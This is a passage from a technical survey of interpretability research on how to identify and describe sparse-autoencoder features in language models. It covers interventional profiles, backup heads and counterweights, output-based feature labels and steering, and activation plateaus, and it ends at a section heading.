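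An interventional profile is mainly evidence for L5, although a profile that records only logits does not identify the pathway behind the effects. It can also be evidence for L6 if effects measured in some contexts or at some strengths correctly predict the effects in other contexts or at other strengths.

Shi and colleagues stress that the levels are different commitments, and that a higher one does not always imply the lower ones. For example, a later layer may use a feature whose value nobody can recover as accurately as L2 requires. L5 doesn't guarantee L3 either. In the two-token example, steering along (1, 0.1) favours token A almost as strongly as steering along (1, 0), so successfully steering towards A would not show which direction the network computes with.

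The levels grade claims about one feature and do not directly settle when two candidates are the same feature. We could use L3's criterion, that their directions match up to sign and scale, or a profile's criterion, that their effects match. These criteria can disagree, and preferring effects requires an argument.

### The causal-role argument

Interpretability researchers want to know what a network does with its internal states. The argument for identifying features by their interventional profiles is that only interventions separate the states a network uses from those that merely correlate with its behaviour, and that states with the same effects everywhere play the same role in the network. On this view, researchers should count states with the same profile as the same feature.

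Philosophers looking for a theory of content have independent reasons to care about what a system does with a state. One is what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren discuss in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). A state that responds to dogs also responds to some horses in bad light, and correlation doesn't determine which it represents. Landau and Keren draw on the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea, who appeal to a state's function to explain what it represents. That function depends partly on the downstream systems that use the state. Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) by considering training. A model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction helps it predict text, so "input-differentiation is wholly subservient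 to output-differentiation".

Neither account makes the causes of a state irrelevant, though. Landau and Keren hold that function depends on both causal origin and downstream use. Even if training creates distinctions only because they help with prediction, describing the resulting state can still require both the distinction and its use.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the input side an explicit condition. On his account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

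- **Information:** the state carries information about the thing.
- **Exploitability:** the system is able to use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
- **Role:** the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman considers the four conditions jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. If someone can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk, the map has effects, but not because of the information it carries about streets. Similarly, a state could have a rich interventional profile without representing anything. The causal-role argument therefore supports claims about what features do much better than claims about what they represent.

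In the claim that only interventions separate use from correlation, "interventions" has to include gradients, which are calculated interventions, as well as actual ones.

A more serious objection is that interventions can produce effects that never occur in the network's normal operation. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers set a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system actively exploits the feature. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is weak evidence about what the latent does at its ordinary values. Hoang and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs with frozen random parts did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. A successful edit therefore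 doesn't prove that a latent is one of the network's own units.

Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping interventions within natural values. Ahmad and colleagues restrict their main claims to doses between −1 and 1, because the responses they measured levelled off beyond a full swap. *The Tangled Web They Weave* describes a stricter method, which changes the input and lets the unmodified network compute everything else. This produces only internal states the network can reach by itself, but changing the input usually alters many features at once, so it is harder to attribute the effect to any one of them.

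The pattern of effects is also better evidence than any single effect. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found directions that encode whether each square is empty, holds the player's piece or holds the opponent's. When they added a vector that flipped one square, the model's predicted moves became consistent with the altered board. Few arbitrary edits would have made the predictions fit the new position, though many would have changed them somehow.

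The last premise concerns states that have the same effects "everywhere", and nobody can test every context. Yetman discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that a state may represent something for one task but not for another. He objects that a map of Toronto should help explain every trip through the city, not just one route. A profile measured on the prompts of one task shows only that two candidates play the same role in that task. That may be all a researcher needs, but it doesn't justify swapping one candidate for the other elsewhere.

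### Backups and counterweights

The hardest practical problem for the argument arises when removing a feature changes nothing because something else produces the same effect. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment. Preventing either one would not have saved the house, but both played a causal role. In the earlier example, where the output is the larger of p and q, removing p has no effect when both are 1, so a profile based only on removing p would look like that of an unused state.

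This happens in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A few attention heads called name movers contribute much of this prediction, and when researchers ablate them, other heads, known as backups, contribute more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether ablation can find eight known backups among the 141 heads outside the main group of three. Ranking heads by their individual ablation effects in the intact model placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much their effects grew once the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

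Interventional profiles therefore need some joint interventions, in which F_c is the computation of a network that has already lost other components. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so researchers can't try them all and need a hypothesis about which components might act as backups.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on in response to damage. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons from their normal values towards the partner prompt's values. At each dose, they measured how much 81 other directions contributed to the correct verdict. They chose these directions because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

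For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed reliably with the dose, roughly along a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Here b is the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. Fifty-two directions, called counterweights, had a negative slope. They push against the verdict when the core neurons are intact, and push less as the signal weakens. The other 16, called relays, had a positive slope and reinforce the core's signal. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B went from a contribution of −2.1 in the intact model to 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models might have thought it was compensating for the damage.

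How far one can trust a profile depends on whether other components act as backups or counterweights. A backup switches on only when the feature disappears, so ablation has little effect even though ordinary changes in the feature may have large ones. A counterweight offsets the feature all the time, so the feature's net effect is small at every strength, and the small ablation effect is accurate. *Causal Interventions* treats single ablations as a lower bound on a component's causal role, but later components can also add to the effect, as relays do.

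Measuring at several intervention strengths helps distinguish a backup from a counterweight, since a backup that switches on should produce a bend and a counterweight a steady slope. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might have fitted equally well. Their evidence is also narrower than their claim to have explained self-repair, because it comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer and from directions chosen for their readable vocabulary. On the GPT-2 small task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all seven as counterweights.

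When a later component partly cancels a feature's effect, the effect can be measured in two ways. Suppose a latent adds 2 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the latent and subtracts 1.5 from the same logit. Removing the latent lowers the logit by 0.5 if the neuron's value is allowed to change. This is the total effect. If the researcher holds the neuron at its original value, removing the latent lowers the logit by 2, which is the direct effect. Both are useful, but a comparison of two profiles has to use the same one for both.

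### Information that the network does not use

Researchers often test for information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. A probe might correctly predict what language a text is in, even though altering the direction it relies on changes nothing. Yetman points out that a probe more complex than the downstream layers might extract information that those layers can't. Even if those layers could use the information, it may not affect the behaviour.

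A direction that the network doesn't use has a profile of zero in every context. If a network used neither its direction for a text's language nor its direction for the author's age, the two would have the same profile, and the causal-role argument would seem to imply that they are one feature. Defenders of the argument can reply that neither is a feature, because a feature is something the network uses. That is a good answer if the goal is to explain the network's behaviour. Someone who wants to monitor the network may still find both directions useful, and can distinguish them only by their activation profiles.

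A profile can also be zero because the researcher tested the wrong contexts. Late in a game of Othello, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. Someone who tested only late positions could find that the board directions have little effect and wrongly conclude that the model does not use the board state.

### Same effects, different triggers

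Suppose two latents share a decoder direction that makes English words less likely, but one is active on French text and the other on German. Like the earlier pair of latents that shared a direction, they have identical steering profiles but different ablation profiles. Ablating the French latent, for example, changes the output only on French text.

An ablation profile thus contains part of the input side, through the strength −fᵢ(h), but not all of it. If ablating a latent has no effect in some context, the latent may have been off, or it may have been on without making a difference. Telling these cases apart requires the activation profile.

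Whether the French and German latents are one feature or two depends partly on whether a researcher is studying the network before or after the layer. The SAE's encoder is not part of the network, and later layers receive only the activation, so if both latents add the same vector in the same context, those layers cannot respond to them differently. But two separate mechanisms earlier in the network may produce that vector. A researcher can therefore treat the latents as one feature when trying to stop the model from avoiding English, but needs to know both triggers to predict when it will do so.

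Claims about representation have to take a latent's triggers into account. Yetman's information condition concerns what a state carries information about, and the French and German latents carry different information. Beckmann and Queloz also cite evidence about both triggers and effects for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. It responds to the bridge across languages and in images, reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present, and changes the model's answers when researchers amplify it.

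## Describing a feature by the outputs it changes

A full interventional profile is too large to read. For a single latent, it could contain logit changes for tens of thousands of tokens, in thousands of contexts and at several intervention strengths. To label the latent, researchers have to compress this record, usually starting with a list of the tokens whose logits the latent raises or lowers most.

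### Finding the affected tokens

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare two ways of making such a list. Vocabulary projection treats a feature's direction v as if it were the final activation. It applies the model's last rescaling step, LayerNorm, and then the unembedding matrix U:

w = U · LayerNorm(v)

The result has one score per token, and the tokens that v promotes most have the highest scores. This takes one matrix multiplication and requires no text. In the two-token example, ignoring the rescaling, the direction (1, 0) gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so its label would be "promotes A".

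The projection misses anything that later layers do in response to the feature. The other method, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call TokenChange, includes these responses because it steers the model. They ran the model on 32 random passages, fixed the feature at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit over all passages and positions.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose a later neuron in the example computes ReLU(x − 4) and adds (0, 2) times the result to the activation. On h = (4, 3), the neuron outputs 0 and the logits are 11 and 10. Steering by 2 along (1, 0) moves the activation to (6, 3). The neuron now outputs 2 and adds (0, 4), so the activation becomes (6, 7) and the logits become 19 and 20. Vocabulary projection would list A first, but steering raises B by 10 and A by only 8. In real models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that the two methods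 often produced similar descriptions. Vocabulary projection worked worst in early layers, where the most computation remains before the logits.

### Testing labels on inputs and outputs

A language model turned each list of tokens into a short description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with standard labels based on top-activating examples, using SAE latents from three models and neurons from a fourth.

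For the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average peak activation was higher on the sentences that should activate it. For the output test, the researchers generated texts while steering with the feature and, separately, with two randomly chosen features. They matched the steering strengths so that each intervention changed the next-token probabilities by a similar amount. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

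Labels based on activating examples generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30%. Labels that combined all three sources of evidence consistently beat labels from any single source on both tests, except on the input test for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. There, the best labels came from a procedure that wrote several candidates and kept the one that best predicted activations.

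Even the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for residual-stream latents and 45 to 50% of the time for features in MLP layers. Some of these failures may be due to the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as fairly noisy. The test is also lenient, since a label only has to distinguish a feature from two random ones. The label "animals" could pass the test for a latent that promotes "dog" and for another that promotes "bird".

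The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests:

| Relation between the input-based and output-based labels | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| The output-based label is more general | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

One feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. The two labels together suggest, though neither would alone, that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

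Output-based descriptions can also help with "dead" latents, which never activate on the text that researchers have collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma-2 2B and built 1,600 prompts for each, using the tokens it promotes and suppresses and the descriptions based on them. Of the residual-stream latents, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those in MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one listed token was enough. The latents that activated were therefore not dead, although with so many prompts, some may have activated by chance.

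### Scoring a label by its effect on generated text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the idea of matching steering strengths from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024). Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in natural language. Their example is a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate it.

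Their intervention score measures how much easier it is to guess a label z after reading text that the model generated under the intervention. Let p(z | text) be the probability that a second language model, the scorer, assigns to the label after reading a text. Then

S = average of log p(z | steered text) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

where the averages run over prompts and generated continuations. If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after steered text and 1 in 10,000 after ordinary text, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A label that fits both texts equally well scores zero, even if it describes them accurately.

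A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word regardless of the prompt, so almost any latent becomes easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal strength. They define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the intervention moves the next-token probabilities from their original values.

In a test of the score on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Scores for output-based labels had a slight negative correlation with scores for labels based on activating text, so latents that were harder to describe by their inputs tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effects. The two labels for each latent were written separately, so the correlation does not measure how often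 an input-based label predicts the wrong effect.

### Choosing latents for steering

People who steer models often choose a latent by its input-based label. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that this practice partly explains why SAEs had performed poorly in comparisons of steering methods. They give each latent an input score and an output score, both based on L, the 20 tokens that rank highest in the latent's vocabulary projection.

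For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and collect the most strongly activating token from each. Calling this collection T,

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the highest value that any latent has there. They then find the token from L that the model ranks highest, and record its rank r and probability p. With V tokens in the vocabulary,

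P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Suppose V is 100,000, and steering moves the highest-ranked token in L from rank 5,000 and a probability of 0.0001 to rank 1 and a probability of 0.6. P rises from about 0.0001 to almost exactly 0.6, so the output score is about 0.6. The rank hardly matters here, because a token with a probability of at least 1% always ranks in the top 100. A high output score therefore mostly reflects the probability of one token after one prompt, which is a very small part of an interventional profile.

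The input score measures only whether the tokens that activate a latent are also the tokens its direction promotes. The latent that is active on business text and promotes words about war could score zero, even if its inputs were perfectly predictable.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and latents in between tended to score low on both. Most latents had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both.

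One latent in layer 8 of the 2B model is active on forms of the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, a latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The few latents that scored high on both behaved a little like the "primary" latent. For example, steering with one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

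Selecting latents by output score improved steering. Without selection, each generated text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from L. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. Using only later layers raised the average to about 0.8. The test is partly circular because the same list L determines both which latents pass and whether steering succeeds.

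AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. It pairs 500 concepts with latents in each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B, and combines ratings of whether a text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table compares the SAE results with prompting and with ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised steering method:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
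| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own rerun, selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filter also removes any concept whose latent fails it, whereas the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. The output score therefore helps predict which latents will steer well, but it does not supply a working latent for a concept that lacks one.

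### Reading both sides from the weights

A latent's encoder vector, the row of W that determines when it is active, can differ from its decoder direction even if the latent represents a single thing, because dictionary directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first latent's encoder vector were also (1, 0), the latent would have a value of 0.6 when only the second direction is present. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) removes this interference, giving 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. Its cosine similarity with the decoder direction (1, 0) is 0.8.

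Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the same similarity in trained SAEs. It averaged about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B, fell to about 0.55 in early layers, and was much lower throughout Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore treat a latent as a pair of vectors. They multiply the encoder vector by the embedding matrix to find which input tokens should activate the latent, and project the decoder vector onto the vocabulary to find which output tokens it should promote.

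They call a latent semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the first layers were semantic when judged by their outputs, compared with over half in the last layer. When latents were judged by their inputs, the proportion was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. Looking only at promoted tokens could therefore make early latents that recognise particular words seem meaningless.

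About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models were classified as semantic based on their outputs, but this proportion depends heavily on the chosen cutoffs, ranging from 10% to 50% in Gemma-2-9B. Changing the cutoffs had much less effect on the pattern across layers.

Liu and Deng tested the predicted outputs by ablation. They paired each semantic latent with a non-semantic one that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. In the 16 layers they tested, removing the semantic latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for its partner. This difference is unsurprising, since nobody had predicted that the partner would affect that token. Removing the semantic latents also changed the overall next-token probabilities far more than removing their partners did. But they tested each semantic latent where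 it was most active and did not match the partners' activation values, so the edits to the semantic latents may have been larger.

Ablation cannot test the predicted inputs in the same way, because it provides no evidence about what activated the latent.

A latent can have a precise role in directing attention without promoting any recognisable group of words, and a list of tokens would miss that role. Each attention head computes a query and a key at every position, and moves more information between positions whose query and key match. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which latents would strongly influence this matching in the next layer. Ablating the latents they expected to affect queries changed the relevant head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating the latents paired with them, depending on the layer.

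### From weights to circuits

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, apply similar ideas to transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. Each of its latents therefore reads what enters the MLP and writes part of what leaves it. If an earlier latent has the value f and decoder direction d, and a later latent has the encoder vector e, the earlier latent's direct contribution to the later one is

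f × (d · e)

The product d · e is fixed by the weights, and only f depends on the text. Their method WeightLens uses this to write labels without a dataset:

1. Compare the latent's encoder vector with the token embeddings and its decoder direction with the output vocabulary, keeping only tokens with exceptionally high scores.
2. Find earlier latents with exceptionally strong connections to this one, and add the input tokens from their labels to the list of candidates.
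3. Run the model on the candidate input tokens and discard those that do not activate the latent.

The last step checks only the input side, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the promoted tokens may be noisy. WeightLens produced validated labels for 59% of latents in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the remaining latents depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them.

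For these latents, the researchers developed CircuitLens, which analyses real passages. It traces a latent's activation back through attention heads to the earlier words that contributed to it, and forward to the words the model generates next. One latent in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B is active on "on" and certain verbs, but mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label based on where it is active would describe prepositions and verbs, and one based only on the next token might miss the phrase. The reading and writing sides can differ in this way even without interference, because a model that predicts text has to turn what it has just read into what should come next.

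CircuitLens holds attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed when it calculates these contributions, so it can miss effects that depend on changing them. Labels from all the methods, including those based on activating examples, scored low on faithfulness, a test of whether steering a latent moves the output in the direction its label implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because a transcoder latent contributes only part of one MLP's output, and other components often provide the same information. The low scores may therefore reflect the weak effects of individual latents as well as wrong labels.

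### Correct directions that do nothing when removed

In a real model, a label can fail because the latent has the wrong direction, is inactive when it should be active, or is poorly described. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, separates the first two problems in a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar direction. By the usual standard, a feature counts as recovered if their absolute cosine similarity is at least 0.9.

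In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were causally inert. They were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them changed nothing. In a well-trained SAE, two were inert. Some inert latents matched the true direction almost perfectly, with similarities of up to 0.9998.

Bal identifies two causes. The first is that the SAEs kept only a fixed number of the highest latent values on each input, and in the degraded SAE a latent with the right direction could be dropped. The second, which also affects good SAEs, arises when a network stores two features in opposite directions, v and −v. A latent with the direction −v perfectly matches both if one ignores the sign. Suppose the activation is 0.8v. If the latent's encoder vector is also −v, its value is ReLU(−0.8) = 0, and ablating it has no effect. But steering by −1 along its direction adds v, which would strengthen the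 feature stored along v.

Bal found five such pairs in which ablation had exactly zero effect while steering strongly and specifically affected the right feature. A label based on steering would be correct for these latents, but they could not be used to detect the feature. The numbers come from an artificial setting chosen to be easy, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is in language models. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a sufficiently similar latent, and one of those latents was inert. A few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so being the closest match was poor evidence that a latent represented the concept.

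### One description can fit several features

Even an accurate output description leaves out most of the interventional profile. In the two-token example, a direction (x, y) raises A by 2x + y and B by x + 2y, so it favours A whenever x is greater than y, which is true of half of all directions. Far fewer directions fit a list of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, but more fit once the list is summarised as a phrase such as "words about war". Latents with different directions, strengths and triggers can all fit that phrase.

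*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods on several tasks and found that choosing the latents whose activations best correlate with a behaviour was not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions closely resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. This is some evidence that successful steering towards a concept does not identify a single latent as the feature.

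Other features may have no suitable description of this kind. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods depend on the model's vocabulary and may work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a token's position. The word-copying latent from earlier has a similar problem, because its list of promoted tokens, averaged over many prompts, could look like noise.

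## Finding directions by how strongly the network responds

The methods described so far start with a candidate, usually a latent that an SAE learned from activations, and then measure its effects. Some researchers hope to find features from the effects alone. They push an activation in some direction, measure how much the later layers change, and treat an unusually strong response as a sign that the direction is a feature. They can measure the response without a label or a collection of activating texts.

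### Why most pushes should fade

If a network computes new features from features in superposition over many layers, the interference between them could build up unless something suppresses it. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) used this idea in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* to predict that small pushes in random directions should have almost no effect on later layers, and that pushes along a feature's direction should start to have an effect at smaller sizes than random pushes do.

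The difference arises because a random push is spread thinly over many features. In d dimensions, a random push of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random push of length 10 changes a typical feature by about 0.36. Among 20,000 features, the largest change would be only about 1.5. If changes smaller than 2 had no effect on later layers, the random push would have no effect on them either. A push of length 10 along one feature would change that feature by 10, which is enough to affect later layers.

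A response curve plots the size of the downstream change against the size of the push. If the suppression hypothesis is right, the curve starts out nearly flat and then rises steeply. The flat part is called an activation plateau. The curve is the part of an interventional profile that covers a single direction at many strengths, with the readout reduced to one number.

Researchers often rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it, so that its length stays the same:

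h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u

Here θ is the angle of rotation, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is the part of the push perpendicular to h, rescaled to length 1. For h = (4, 3) and a push towards (1, 0), u is (0.6, −0.8), and rotating by 30° gives about (4.96, 0.60). The length is still 5, but the second coordinate has fallen from 3 to 0.6, because rotation, unlike steering, weakens what the activation already contained.

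### Early measurements in GPT-2

In 2024, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner used optimisation to search for directions that change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Many of the directions they found steered the model in interpretable ways, which suggested that directions that produce strong responses tend to be meaningful.

Heimersheim and Mendel measured response curves in GPT-2 small by perturbing an early layer at the last token of ten-token passages. Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the next-token probabilities until about 40°. The probabilities changed immediately when they started from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

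Testing the second prediction required feature directions. As a substitute, the researchers used the direction from one real activation to another, which they expected to change only a few hundred features. The plateau ended sooner in these directions than in directions towards artificial activations.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from an activation x towards a target y means adding a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. They instead added the difference between two other, unrelated activations. These changes had smaller effects, and real activations gave almost the same result as artificial ones. Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he had become less confident in its result about sensitive directions.

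Later work gives more support to the plateaus themselves. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) found that these stable regions emerge during training and become more sharply defined in larger models. They also seem to depend on the particular combination of features in an activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents, matching how often the latents were active and the angles between their directions. The plateaus around these activations were still less pronounced than those around real ones.

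### Testing contrastive directions

*Finding features in Transformers*, a research update posted on LessWrong, tested the second prediction with better candidates. The researchers built contrastive directions by taking the difference between the average activations of two classes of prompts. Each class contained thirty prompts, and each prompt was paired with one in the other class that differed in only one respect. For example, "The sun rises in the" was paired with its Mandarin translation. The three contrasts were English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female.

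The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. For each contrast, they took ten held-out prompts from one class and rotated their last-token activations towards the other class. They did this at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs. They then measured the distance between the original and perturbed activations at the second-to-last layer.

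They compared the contrastive directions with two alternatives:

- **SAE directions:** the decoder directions of ten latents that were among the most active on the held-out prompt.
- **Random directions:** differences between the activations of randomly chosen web texts. These are a stricter baseline than uniformly random vectors because they favour directions in which activations naturally vary.

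The contrastive directions produced a response at much smaller angles than the SAE or random directions did. In most cases, the SAE directions behaved much like the random ones. The published curves cover all three contrasts in Gemma, but only English to Mandarin in Llama and Qwen.

The SAE test strengthened latents that were already active, while the contrastive test introduced something new. This difference doesn't seem to explain the results, because the researchers got similar ones with latents chosen at random and with latents active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents on English prompts.

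The ordering was the same in further checks, all on the English–Mandarin contrast in Gemma, in which the researchers added vectors without keeping the length constant, measured the response by cosine distance or by the change in next-token probabilities, and perturbed layer 8 instead of layer 2. Plateaus were weaker at layer 8, as expected with fewer layers left to suppress the perturbation, but the contrastive directions still stood out. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% when the rotation was about 20°, close to where the response curve peaked.

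The researchers called these results preliminary but took them as evidence that SAEs do not find the features a model computes with. That conclusion depends on whether a strong response is a good test for a feature.

### One feature or a bundle?

A contrastive direction may not be a single feature. Averaging over thirty pairs cancels much of what varies from pair to pair, but keeps everything that consistently separates the classes. English and Mandarin prompts differ in script, vocabulary, grammar and the way they split into tokens. Lee and Heimersheim make the general point with a formula. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is

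x − y ≈ (f₁(x) − f₁(y)) d₁ + (f₂(x) − f₂(y)) d₂ + …

which can contain many features at once. A bundle of this kind might produce a strong response because its parts have a large combined effect. An individual SAE latent could be a real feature and produce a weak response because its role is narrow.

In a follow-up study, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions with mixtures of those directions. Suppose the plateau ends after a push of size t₁ along one direction alone, or t₂ along another. They modelled the mixed pushes that end the plateau, with parts s₁ and s₂, by the curve

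(s₁/t₁)ᵖ + (s₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1

and fitted the exponent p. If t₁ and t₂ are both 10 and p is 2, an equal mixture ends the plateau at (7.1, 7.1), which also has length 10, so the network treats the mixture like either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to be longer. In the extreme case, where each direction has its own independent threshold, it has to reach (10, 10), which has length 14.1.

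An exponent of 2 would not fit the suppression hypothesis, because the response would then depend on a weighted sum of squares. Such a sum cannot favour more directions than the space has dimensions, and superposition requires more features than dimensions.

The main tests used Gemma-2-9B and 30 short web texts. The last column below, calculated from the median p, shows how much further an equal mixture has to be pushed than if p were 2.

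| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 5% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 3% |
| Found by Mack and Turner's method | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Differences of random activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | About 0 |
| Uniformly random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | About 0 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | About 0 |

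The difference between candidate features and baselines is small but consistent. For contrastive directions, it appeared in six models and remained when the researchers changed the layers, readout and threshold. The exponent also fell steadily towards 2 as they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones. In a small artificial network with known features, the true directions had exponents between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents between 2.3 and 2.6. Contrastive directions could therefore only approximate features that have higher exponents.

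The directions could also still be bundles of features. Suppose that four perpendicular features are equally sensitive, that p is 4, and that the response depends on the sum of the fourth powers of the changes in each feature. A push of length 1 along a single feature gives a sum of 1, and the same push along an equal mixture of two features gives 2 × (1/√2)⁴ = ½. Now suppose that one direction is an equal mixture of features 1 and 2, and another is an equal mixture of features 3 and 4. A push along either bundle gives ½, and a push along an equal mixture of the two bundles gives 4 × (½)⁴ = ¼. Mixing halves the sum in both cases, so the fitted exponent is 4 whether the original directions are single features or bundles. In this model, a high exponent shows that two directions affect largely separate sets of features, but not that either set contains only one feature.

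The follow-up also complicates the first study's conclusion about SAEs, since the SAE latents tested in the follow-up had exponents above 2. Both results can be true, because the first study measured how far one has to push along a direction, while the exponent adjusts for that distance and compares the direction only with its mixtures. The studies also chose their latents differently. SAE directions may be special to the network even if it takes a large push to show it.

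### Other reasons for plateaus

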